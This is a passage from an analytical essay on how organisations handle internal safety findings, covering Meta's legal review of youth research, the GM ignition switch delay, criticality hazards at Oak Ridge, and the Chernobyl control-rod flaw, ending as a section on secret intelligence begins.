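Four documents containing messages between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023, give the most direct view of the lawyers' role. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025). In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use that material. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

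Williams ruled that privilege didn't protect the messages because of the crime-fraud exception, which applies when a company uses legal advice to further serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so, but did not decide whether it had. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The federal court also found that Meta had not sought to destroy evidence by editing internal documents (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn’t engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In July, the District of Columbia's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order, on the narrow ground that it contained no clear and indisputable error.

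The judges disagreed more about privilege than about what the lawyers did. Meta didn't challenge the accuracy of the messages Williams read. In the California litigation, a magistrate judge protected messages from lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to hand over the original version, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Meta says its lawyers help make research summaries clear and accurate, and that nobody deleted or destroyed findings. It is therefore reasonably well established that lawyers pressed for changes to research, but much less clear how often researchers complied, or whether an executive made a different decision as a result.

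In August 2026, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege doesn't cover, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Her view could weaken the lawyers' control over research. She also doubted that Sattizahn's evidence about virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

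In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, and a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. Neither verdict adds much evidence about who saw which findings. The states' trial, which began in August, was mainly about what Meta had told the public. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at the company, testified that its internal research found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than it publicly acknowledged. The states also confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about publicly promoting a feature called "Take a Break". An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*. If executives knowingly misled the public about such figures, they must have known them, so this evidence tends to count against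 restricted access as an explanation for their decisions.

Meta settled with 52 attorneys general during the trial's second week for up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that an independent auditor would have access to staff, raw data and internal documents, and could take concerns directly to the states. Most of the auditor's recommendations would not bind Meta, and the public probably wouldn't see the reports.

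### From leaks to restriction to discounting

There is good evidence that leaks led Meta to restrict internal access. Meta cited leaks as its reason for closing the Integrity groups, and its executives discussed tighter control within days of the Journal's story. Bosworth denied that he was responding to a specific leak and pointed to the company's size. But the company had been very large for years, so its size doesn't explain why it acted that autumn.

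The legal reviews probably had more than one cause. They began soon after the leak, but regulators and plaintiffs later gave Meta further reasons to be careful, and Haugen's documents had helped bring about some of the lawsuits. Restricting a finding to a closed group can prevent a leak, but a court can still order the company to hand it over unless it is legally privileged or was never recorded. Fear of litigation can therefore lead a company to avoid producing a finding at all, rather than only limit who reads it.

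The evidence that restricting access then led Meta to discount findings is much weaker. Meta was already setting aside unwelcome results, such as Project Mercury's, when its staff could read research widely. The executives who heard children in virtual reality knew they were there without reading a report. Restriction may have made the discounting worse. The best evidence for this is the German report and the presentation that lawyers advised on, but neither has been linked to a particular decision.

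Discounting findings can also cause leaks. In 2021, one engineer warned that closed groups might lead to more leaks from disillusioned employees. Four years later, the virtual reality researchers went to Congress after concluding that the company did not want to know what they had found.

Whether Meta produced less research overall after the leak is uncertain, because there is no comparable public count for earlier years. Meta says it has approved about three dozen studies on social issues affecting young people since 2022, and hundreds more on other youth-related subjects. The number of studies also doesn't show what researchers were allowed to ask. In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter to Zuckerberg, senators cited whistleblowers' claims that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image, and that Meta refused proposals to study those topics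 directly.

An executive who doesn't know that researchers avoided such questions may become more confident that a product is safe when nobody has tested whether it is. The release committee made the same mistake when it took silence for a clean result.

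## General Motors and the faulty ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, because their ignition could switch off while they were being driven. A GM engineer had approved the ignition switch in 2002, knowing that it was too weak. Over the next twelve years, committees, investigators and lawyers at GM each learned part of what was wrong, but separate departments, poor records and fear of lawsuits kept them from combining what they knew. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, GM had no tents or closed groups around the subject.

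Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the delay for GM's directors and set out his findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). In June 2014, he and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, answered questions under oath in Congress. The transcript is *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2016).

### How a loose switch disabled the airbags

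A catch inside the ignition switch is meant to hold the key at "run". GM's specification called for a resistance to turning, or torque, of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5. A 310-gram weight hanging five centimetres to one side of the lock would overcome even the minimum of 15. The switch fell below that minimum, so a heavy key ring, a knee or a pothole could turn it to "accessory" or "off".

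The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. To restart the car, she first had to shift into neutral or park, which few people would think to do in traffic. The frontal airbags also shut down, so they might not inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers considered the stall but not the loss of the airbags. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car, so they classed the fault as a customer convenience problem. Three engineers later told congressional staff that they had no idea where the torque specification came from, so they were unlikely to notice what else depended on it.

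In February 2005, GM warned dealers, but not customers, that low torque could cause a "stall", and suggested lighter key rings. According to Valukas, engineers then took two "best solutions" to a committee whose members came from different vehicle systems, so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. Neither solution improved the switch. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), a stronger switch would have cost less than a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 for new tooling, and GM decided that this was "not an acceptable business case". A later bulletin to dealers avoided the word "stalling" because GM believed customers might associate it with safety.

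At least one employee also disagreed. In October 2005, she hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour in a new Chevrolet Impala, a different model with a similar fault, and the car shut off in front of another driver. She wrote to colleagues that this was a serious safety problem and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014. She recognised the danger without knowing about the airbag problem, so the engineers' ignorance of it only partly excuses them.

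### The change that investigators could not find

In April 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch, authorised a stronger spring but kept the old part number, although GM's rules required a new one. Airbag failures fell sharply in later cars, but investigators who compared model years found the same part listed throughout. Over the years, colleagues asked DeGiorgio four times whether anything had changed, and he said no. He later told Valukas that he should have changed the number.

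A fact is less likely to be considered when only one person knows it, but sharing it with more people does little good if none of them understands why it matters. DeGiorgio was not quite the only person who knew about the increased torque. In June 2006, five GM employees received an email that mentioned it. Those whom Valukas's team could find worked mostly on warranties, knew nothing about the airbag failures and saw no significance in the message.

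In March 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked GM about Cobalt and Ion crashes in which airbags had not inflated. The company's product investigators, whose job was to find root causes, declined to investigate. GM instead assigned the matter to an investigator attached to the legal department, who kept a chart of the crashes, but little else happened for two years.

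After a fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper had already linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. His report sat in GM's legal files for about six years, and only a legal assistant opened the file in that time. The investigators didn't know the report was there, though nobody had forbidden them to read it.

By 2009, GM's investigators suspected the switch. The investigator with the chart asked DeGiorgio whether it had changed. DeGiorgio again said it had not, and the investigator could not disprove this from the records. An expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt on her 29th birthday, later found the difference by taking two switches apart and comparing them. GM learned of it at a deposition in April 2013, and its own outside expert did not confirm it until about October. Valukas believes GM would have found the fault without the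 lawsuit, because its investigation was already well advanced.

### What the lawyers knew

GM's lawyers began to see crashes and claims related to the switch in early 2006. According to ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, one group in the legal department handled safety and another handled product liability lawsuits. Both had members on the committees that decided whether to settle a case. Some engineers supported these committees, but the product investigators belonged to a different group. The investigators therefore found it hard to see a pattern across the settlement files unless a lawyer pointed it out. Valukas criticised the lawyers for, among other things, failing to identify such patterns.

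Legal privilege gives lawyers a reason to keep settlement reviews to themselves. A review may contain a frank estimate of how badly a jury would react, which the other side could use. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The lawyers could have told the product investigators how many people had crashed in Cobalts without their airbags inflating, and kept their opinion of each lawsuit private. This would have worked much like a tear-line summary.

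In several cases, outside law firms warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages, which courts impose to punish especially bad conduct. Such a warning is also a kind of safety finding, because it implies that a jury might think the company had knowingly left people in danger. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's lawyers failed to heed these warnings. They also treated the matter as routine and did not alert the general counsel, Michael Millikin. He told senators that he first learned of the defect in the first week of February 2014, and that some of his lawyers "didn't do their jobs" (Millikin, *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*).

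Privilege doesn't explain why the warnings never reached Millikin, because he ran the legal department and his lawyers could show him anything in its files without weakening the company's protection in court. They seem to have had no firm duty to tell him and no habit of doing so. Senator Claire McCaskill wanted to know what he had known, why he had not known more, and why he had kept his job (Senate Commerce Committee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015).

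In 2012, a newly recruited GM lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the cars. He concluded from his colleagues' answers that lawyers raised problems and engineers decided what to do, according to a newspaper column quoted in Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel*. The law professor W. Bradley Wendel, writing in Jotwell, suggests that the lawyers confused two roles. An advocate defends the company against each claim, whereas a counsellor should tell it that the claims have a common cause. Wendel also points out that these lawyers were experienced and trusted, and that some led committees that decided on recalls. They therefore had more power to act than the recruit's conclusion implied.

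### Meetings without notes

Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* reports that he regarded this belief as something of an urban myth. The belief was plausible, because in 2008 GM had trained some staff to avoid certain words in writing. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives "does not perform to design" as an example of the approved language.

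An unwritten finding is harder to recover than a restricted one, because no one can request access to it. When Valukas tried to learn why GM had closed its first investigation of the switch in 2005, he found no notes, and everyone who had attended the meeting said somebody else was responsible. The 2008 training came too late to have caused the lack of notes, but fear of lawyers or ordinary carelessness may have.

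Two guests on The Diane Rehm Show (2014) disagreed about how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, thought that more transparency at GM and the regulator would have made it far less likely. The reporter David Shepardson thought that secrecy mattered less than a lack of basic record-keeping. For the 2005 meeting, the evidence fits Shepardson's view better, because nobody has found a document that GM withheld.

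### Twenty months outside the recall process

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew by the spring of 2012, late in the delay, that the switch could disable airbags and that people had died in crashes where it might have done so. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, and the company admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers.

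During that time, staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could fully package and explain the problem. Dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, and GM certified that the cars' ignition systems met all safety standards. Working offline restricted access in the strict sense, because it kept the finding from the people whose job was to order recalls. The case reached them in December 2013, but according to Barra they still did not receive all the information. They approved a recall at the end of January.

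The February recall covered about 700,000 vehicles, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and the total later grew to about 2.6 million worldwide. GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late, under a consent order with NHTSA (2014).

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. It counted only deaths it attributed to failed airbags, so it left out a back-seat passenger killed in the same crash as someone on its list. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). Families had submitted 473 death claims, Just Auto reported.

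The figure of 124 is also inexact. The fund didn't carry out technical evaluations or consider whether drivers had been negligent, and 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as alcohol or an unworn seatbelt (Autoblog, 2015). Another factor doesn't rule out the switch, since a drunk driver can also die because an airbag fails.

GM's most senior people appear to have known very little about the faulty switch. Barra had led product development since 2011, and an executive who worked on the airbag problem in 2012 reported to her for part of that time. She testified that he never mentioned it and that she learned of the switch on 31 January 2014. An anonymous source told the Wall Street Journal that the directors never received the internal reports on the switch (Huddleston, 2014). They might not have asked for them, since Vlasic (2014) found that the board had rarely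 discussed vehicle safety until recently.

### Cost, classification and committees

Cost is an obvious possible explanation. The U.S. Attorney's Office found that GM had also rejected an improved key head costing less than a dollar per car. Fitting it to 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $2.6 million, compared with the $594.5 million that the compensation fund later paid. But when GM released Valukas's report in June 2014, Barra said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*.

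Both accounts can be true. The engineers had decided that the fault was an inconvenience before they refused to spend the money, so they did not think they were compromising safety. Valukas wrote that the classification "directly impacted the level of urgency" (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). Patient Safety Solutions notes that he also remarked often on how hard it was to reclassify a problem at GM.

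The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, doubts that the classification was an honest mistake. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, it pointed out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls in the industry, and that GM had lost a court case on the issue. In June 2004, GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles for stalling. The company as a whole therefore knew that a stall could be dangerous, but it is less certain whether the engineers who made the classification knew.

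The committees made matters worse. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody carries it out. Several groups handled parts of the same problem, so each could assume that another would finish the job. This explains the lack of progress between 2007 and 2011 better than cost does, because GM had already fixed the switch in new cars. But neither misclassification nor confusion among committees can explain why people who knew about the airbags in 2012 kept the problem out of the recall process.

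The record of the regulator, NHTSA, suggests that GM's internal barriers were not solely to blame. Between 2004 and 2007, GM sent NHTSA 19 summary reports of deaths that might have involved the switch, and NHTSA asked for more documents on 17 of them, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re*. NHTSA still missed the defect, and congressional staff blamed failures in how it analysed and responded to the information it had (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014). However, NHTSA did not know that GM had quietly changed the switch.

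### An investigator hired by GM

GM chose and paid Valukas, whose law firm, Jenner & Block, already worked for the company. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It complained that he had ignored the early reports of deaths, as well as documents showing that senior management regarded stalling as a safety defect. Valukas answered that his job was to establish the facts for the board, and that he had not exonerated anyone. He also admitted to Congress that his team could not interview witnesses from Delphi, the company that made the switch.

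The prosecutors' findings support much of Valukas's account, but they don't confirm it independently, because GM gave prosecutors facts from its own investigation. The findings are more informative where they differ from his. Valukas found no evidence that anyone who recognised a safety problem had deliberately hidden it. A year later, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose one, and prosecutors described deliberate steps to keep the investigation offline. His account of confusion is persuasive for the years before 2012, but the prosecutors' version deserves more weight for the last 20 months.

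Valukas's report was marked as privileged on its cover, but GM still gave Congress a redacted copy and volunteered other privileged material to prosecutors. Privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it, so a company that cites it as a reason for silence is usually choosing not to disclose.

### New routes for warnings

GM dismissed 15 people, including lawyers, and moved recall decisions to the highest levels of the company. It appointed a vice-president for vehicle safety and a senior lawyer to help him share information quickly across departments. It also added 35 safety investigators and began the Speak Up For Safety programme. Barra accepted Valukas's recommendations that named people sign off whenever GM closes a problem without action, and that GM never close a safety issue for lack of a business case. GM now treats any stall caused by a defect as a safety matter. The settlement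 with prosecutors also required GM to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor to review how it shares engineering data and handles recalls.

Between January and mid-June 2014, GM announced 44 recalls, covering more than 20 million vehicles. McCaskill considered the record number a good sign. The increase shows that GM had become much more willing to recall cars, but a company under criminal investigation has strong reasons to search its files, whether or not warnings now reach decision-makers more reliably. Nearly all the new investigators also came from inside GM.

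Steven Oakley's experience is more direct evidence, though he is only one employee. He had told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost his job for doing so. By the June hearing he had raised new concerns, and Barra said GM was investigating them. But Representative Diana DeGette told her that, according to a source close to the company, the dismissals had made other employees more afraid of losing their jobs.

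## Nuclear hazards kept from the people running the plants

No rule stopped General Motors' investigators from learning what was wrong with the ignition switch. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, an Army rule kept staff at a uranium plant from learning what could start an accidental chain reaction. The Army relaxed the rule in 1944 after a physicist objected. Soviet reactor designers later knew that an emergency shutdown system could briefly raise a reactor's power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not. Soviet operators learned of the hazard only after it had probably helped to destroy a reactor.

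### Amount, spacing and water

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, and the Army wanted to keep the laboratory's information in one place. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his memoir of working there, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not exactly how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what they were doing at all. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* describes a chemist at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant who had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk imprisonment.

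When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape, other atoms absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and a growing reaction can quickly give off enough radiation to kill people nearby.

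The amount of uranium matters because neutrons escape through the surface. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), explains that the critical mass depends on how quickly neutrons leave the material compared with how quickly they appear in it. Doubling the radius of a ball of uranium gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

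Spacing matters because a neutron that escapes from one container can enter the next. Suppose two identical drums each have a k of 0.9. Each is safe alone, and an inspector who checked them separately would pass both. But if they stand so close that each split in one drum also causes an average of 0.12 splits in the other, k for the pair is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and the reaction grows.

Water has the largest effect because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. According to Feynman, the Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so it saw no danger. It did not know that in water a tenth or even a hundredth of that amount might be dangerous. Feynman's fractions are rough, but they put the dangerous amount somewhere between 200 grams and two kilograms.

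### Five minutes at a window

Los Alamos discovered the danger by accident. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, over the Army's objections. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large tank of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked, "Won't it explode?" According to Richard Feynman, the Army first took this as proof that it should never have let any information out, because now everyone was upset.

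J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely collect in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with both sets of results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the many boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall.

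The remedies were simple. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these instructions without explaining how neutrons worked. This would have been a kind of tear-line summary, giving the rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow a set of safety rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

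The engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plants. When Feynman came back a few months later to check the drawings of a new plant, he could not tell whether one symbol stood for a valve or a window. He pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had identified a real problem. They could recognise it because they now understood why uranium must not build up, which a list of rules would not have taught them.

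Feynman saw a similar change at Los Alamos. A team of young soldiers had been running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman credits only the explanation, but he had also just replaced a distracted supervisor, so the ninefold increase overstates the explanation's effect.

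### How far the memoir holds up

Other accounts support the outline of Feynman's story. A biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped Oak Ridge engineers work out how to store material safely. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge* adds that Y-12 kept enriched solution in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons, in potentially unsafe arrangements in several buildings. That account draws partly on a biography of Feynman, so it may not be fully independent of him. The account of the conversation with the colonel comes from Feynman himself, who told it decades later and is its hero.

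The official record also suggests that some of the ignorance came from a lack of data rather than from secrecy. In a history reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a Los Alamos training manual (Schlesser, 1992), the physicist Hugh Paxton wrote that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, because experiments had to wait for enriched uranium and plutonium. An Oak Ridge team did some of the earliest experiments in 1946. So in 1944 nobody could have given the plant exact measured limits, even without the Army's rule. The rule held back the general knowledge that water made small amounts dangerous.

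Scientists elsewhere at Oak Ridge had that knowledge. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) recounts that they started a nuclear reactor in November 1943, and that it went critical sooner than planned because they had overestimated how much uranium it needed.

Accidents also happened to people who fully understood the hazards. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* reports that in June 1945 water seeped between blocks of enriched uranium at Los Alamos itself and started a chain reaction. Louis Slotin, who had helped to start the Oak Ridge reactor and knew the danger as well as anyone, later died in an experiment with plutonium. After his death, Los Alamos began running such experiments by remote control.

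### How a shutdown could raise the power

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. That August, experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted a Soviet account that put nearly all the blame on the operators. They revised this view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which also contains a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

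The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. At Oak Ridge, water was dangerous because it slowed neutrons. In an RBMK the graphite already does that, and the water mainly affects the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Removing water therefore tends to raise the power.

Operators controlled the reaction by moving 211 rods in and out of a core seven metres tall. Most rods had an upper part that absorbed neutrons and a length of graphite hanging below it. An emergency shutdown from the fully raised position went as follows:

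1. Before the shutdown, the absorber was above the core. The graphite sat in the middle of it, with 1.25 metres of water above and below.
2. As the rod came down, the absorber entered the top of the core and reduced the power there. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom rose.
3. The rod moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.
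4. The extra heat turned more cooling water into steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, and the power rose further.

The effect normally did no harm, because some rods were already partly lowered and their absorbers took effect immediately. Operators measured this protection as a margin, the equivalent number of rods still in the core. Research after the accident found that with a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown strongly suppressed the reaction. With about 15 rods, a shutdown did little in the first six seconds, and with seven it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

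On the night of the Chernobyl accident, staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen unexpectedly, and they had raised almost all the control rods to bring it back up. A later calculation from the plant's magnetic tape put the reactivity margin at the equivalent of eight control rods. An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later.

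The timing fits the rod effect, but the cause is not certain. Nuclear Engineering International describes another explanation, that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off the boiling. Shteynberg's commission found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button, which counts against that explanation. The IAEA's experts thought the rods had probably been decisive, but that this hardly mattered because the designers had known about a fault that could have destroyed the reactor and had not removed it.

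### Who received the warnings

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in a ministry commission's resolution the following year, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the RBMK, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission took this as a sign that people at the ministry understood the design was at fault, and nobody told those in charge of the RBMK plants.

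The plants did get a new rule requiring them to have the chief engineer's permission to continue below a margin of 26 rods and to shut down below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and elsewhere thought the rule was about spreading power evenly through the core. They had the instruction without the explanation, as the colonel had first proposed for Oak Ridge.

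Start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor 4 provided direct evidence of the rod effect in late 1983. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

The design institute was calmer. In February 1984 its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, described the tests in a letter, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in an amateur translation. When 24 emergency rods moved together, the reaction had briefly gained about 3% of the reactivity that would make it run away too fast to control. Cherkashov called this "a known phenomenon" and said it had never appeared when all the rods dropped at once, because some were always partly lowered already. He proposed several changes to the rods. Until these were made, he wanted operators to raise no more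 than 150 rods completely and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

This limit was weak. With 150 of the 211 rods fully raised, the other 61 would add up to only about four complete rods (61 × 0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.4), far below the existing minimum of 15. Even so, nobody added the limit to the operating instructions or redesigned the rods before the accident.

The letter's mailing list includes Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of Chernobyl, so the warning may have reached the top of the plant two years before the explosion. It is unclear why it went no further. A secrecy rule may have stopped him from sharing it, or he may have thought it wasn't urgent because the letter said decisions had already been made. The IAEA's experts wrote of poor communication and a lack of follow-up, which suggests that neglect mattered at least as much as secrecy.

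### What the operators knew

The operators expected the emergency button to stop the reactor under any conditions. They knew about the minimum margin of 15 rods but not that the shutdown system depended on it. The control room had no display or alarm for the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, so the operators probably did not know how low the margin was during the test.

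The operators still made serious mistakes. They had run the reactor below the minimum for several hours the previous day, and Shteynberg's commission assumed this was deliberate. When they could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, they went ahead at about 200 instead of stopping to think. The IAEA's experts still considered such decisions badly judged. The operators only partly understood the rule they broke, and they might have broken it even if they had understood it fully, although the commission thought they might have acted differently if they had known the danger.

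The explanation would have had to reach the operators before they raised the rods. After that, the commission thought, any use of the emergency system would probably have damaged the core. Even operators who followed the rules could have faced much the same problem. After an automatic cut in power, a reactor's margin could fall from a permissible 26 rods to below 15 in about an hour, and shutting the reactor down then might have caused the same accident.

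Dyatlov made a related objection about another dangerous condition in his reply to the IAEA's experts in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that if a reactor can explode in a state its operators cannot avoid, its use should be forbidden, and that explaining the danger to them achieves nothing. He had his own conduct to defend, but the argument has force. Telling the operators was the quickest protection available in 1984, but it was no substitute for new rods.

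### The people who were informed

Restricted access explains much less about the behaviour of the designers and officials, who had the test results and a clear warning from the Kurchatov Institute. Many apparently believed that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never arise. The designers had seen a small effect in a test, but according to Shteynberg's commission they never calculated how bad the consequences could be, so this belief was not an informed judgement.

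Secrecy may have made that easier by keeping critics away. The IAEA's experts thought an independent review would surely have exposed the faults. But until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

The need for electricity was also a reason for delay. RBMKs supplied a large share of the power on their grids, so the designers rejected the usual practice of dropping the rods rapidly in every emergency. Instead, the shutdown system lowered the power in a controlled way after most faults. The designers knew the relevant facts when they made this choice between safety and output.

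### Why the Army gave way

Feynman's standing helped him mainly because he spoke for Oppenheimer. If the colonel had refused, Los Alamos would have disclaimed responsibility, and any accident would have been the Army's fault. The Kurchatov Institute had at least as much scientific standing and warned of the danger in strong terms. But it shared responsibility for the RBMK, so it could not disclaim responsibility for the reactor's safety without accusing itself.

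The colonel also needed nobody else's agreement, and he only had to decide whether a few engineers and managers could be told some physics. In the Soviet Union, one ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and another for running the plants, and both would have had to cooperate to replace the rods. That helps to explain why the rods were not replaced sooner, but not why the operators weren't told about the problem, since telling them would have taken almost no effort.

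The silence is easier to explain as a way to avoid blame. The staff at Oak Ridge had no error to hide, and the Army could present its change of mind as a sensible precaution. Soviet designers, however, had repeatedly called the RBMK extremely safe, and officials had attributed the Leningrad accident to a faulty part. A frank explanation to the operators would have contradicted both claims.

Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether all three are necessary. The cases also differ in cost, since spacing out boxes is much cheaper than refitting a fleet of working reactors. A chain reaction at Oak Ridge would have delayed the project that the secrecy was meant to protect, so the Army had its own reason to listen. Oak Ridge is also well known partly because Feynman told the story so well. If the Army refused similar requests from other physicists, those cases may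 be less well known.

The months after the explosion are a better test of the role of blame, because the reactor, the institutes and most of the people stayed the same. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, told his director that the design was responsible, and he soon wrote to the country's leaders as well. Within about six weeks, officials had announced that RBMKs would keep nearly all their rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and double the minimum margin to 30. In the report they took to Vienna in August, Soviet experts admitted the problem with steam, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows, but left out the rod effect. They first acknowledged it abroad in 1987, more than a year after they had begun to correct it.

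## Secret intelligence in 1940 and before the Iraq war

Readers of secret intelligence often see a conclusion without knowing who supplied it, much as the operators at Chernobyl had a rule without the reason for it. Intelligence services hide their sources because exposure can get a spy killed, and an enemy who discovers that his code is broken will change it. But the secrecy may have led British commanders in 1940 to put too little trust in accurate reports. American analysts trusted a liar far too much before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

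Most intelligence reports are about an enemy rather than the organisation's own product, so they aren't strictly safety findings. The doubts that some CIA officers raised about the source who lied are much closer to safety findings, because they concerned the agency's own work and were relevant to a decision to go to war.

### An invented agent

From early 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read some German military messages enciphered on Enigma machines. To protect this secret, officials rewrote the decrypts as reports from a spy. Winston Churchill, who knew the real source, called it "Boniface" so that any German who came across the name would look for an agent.

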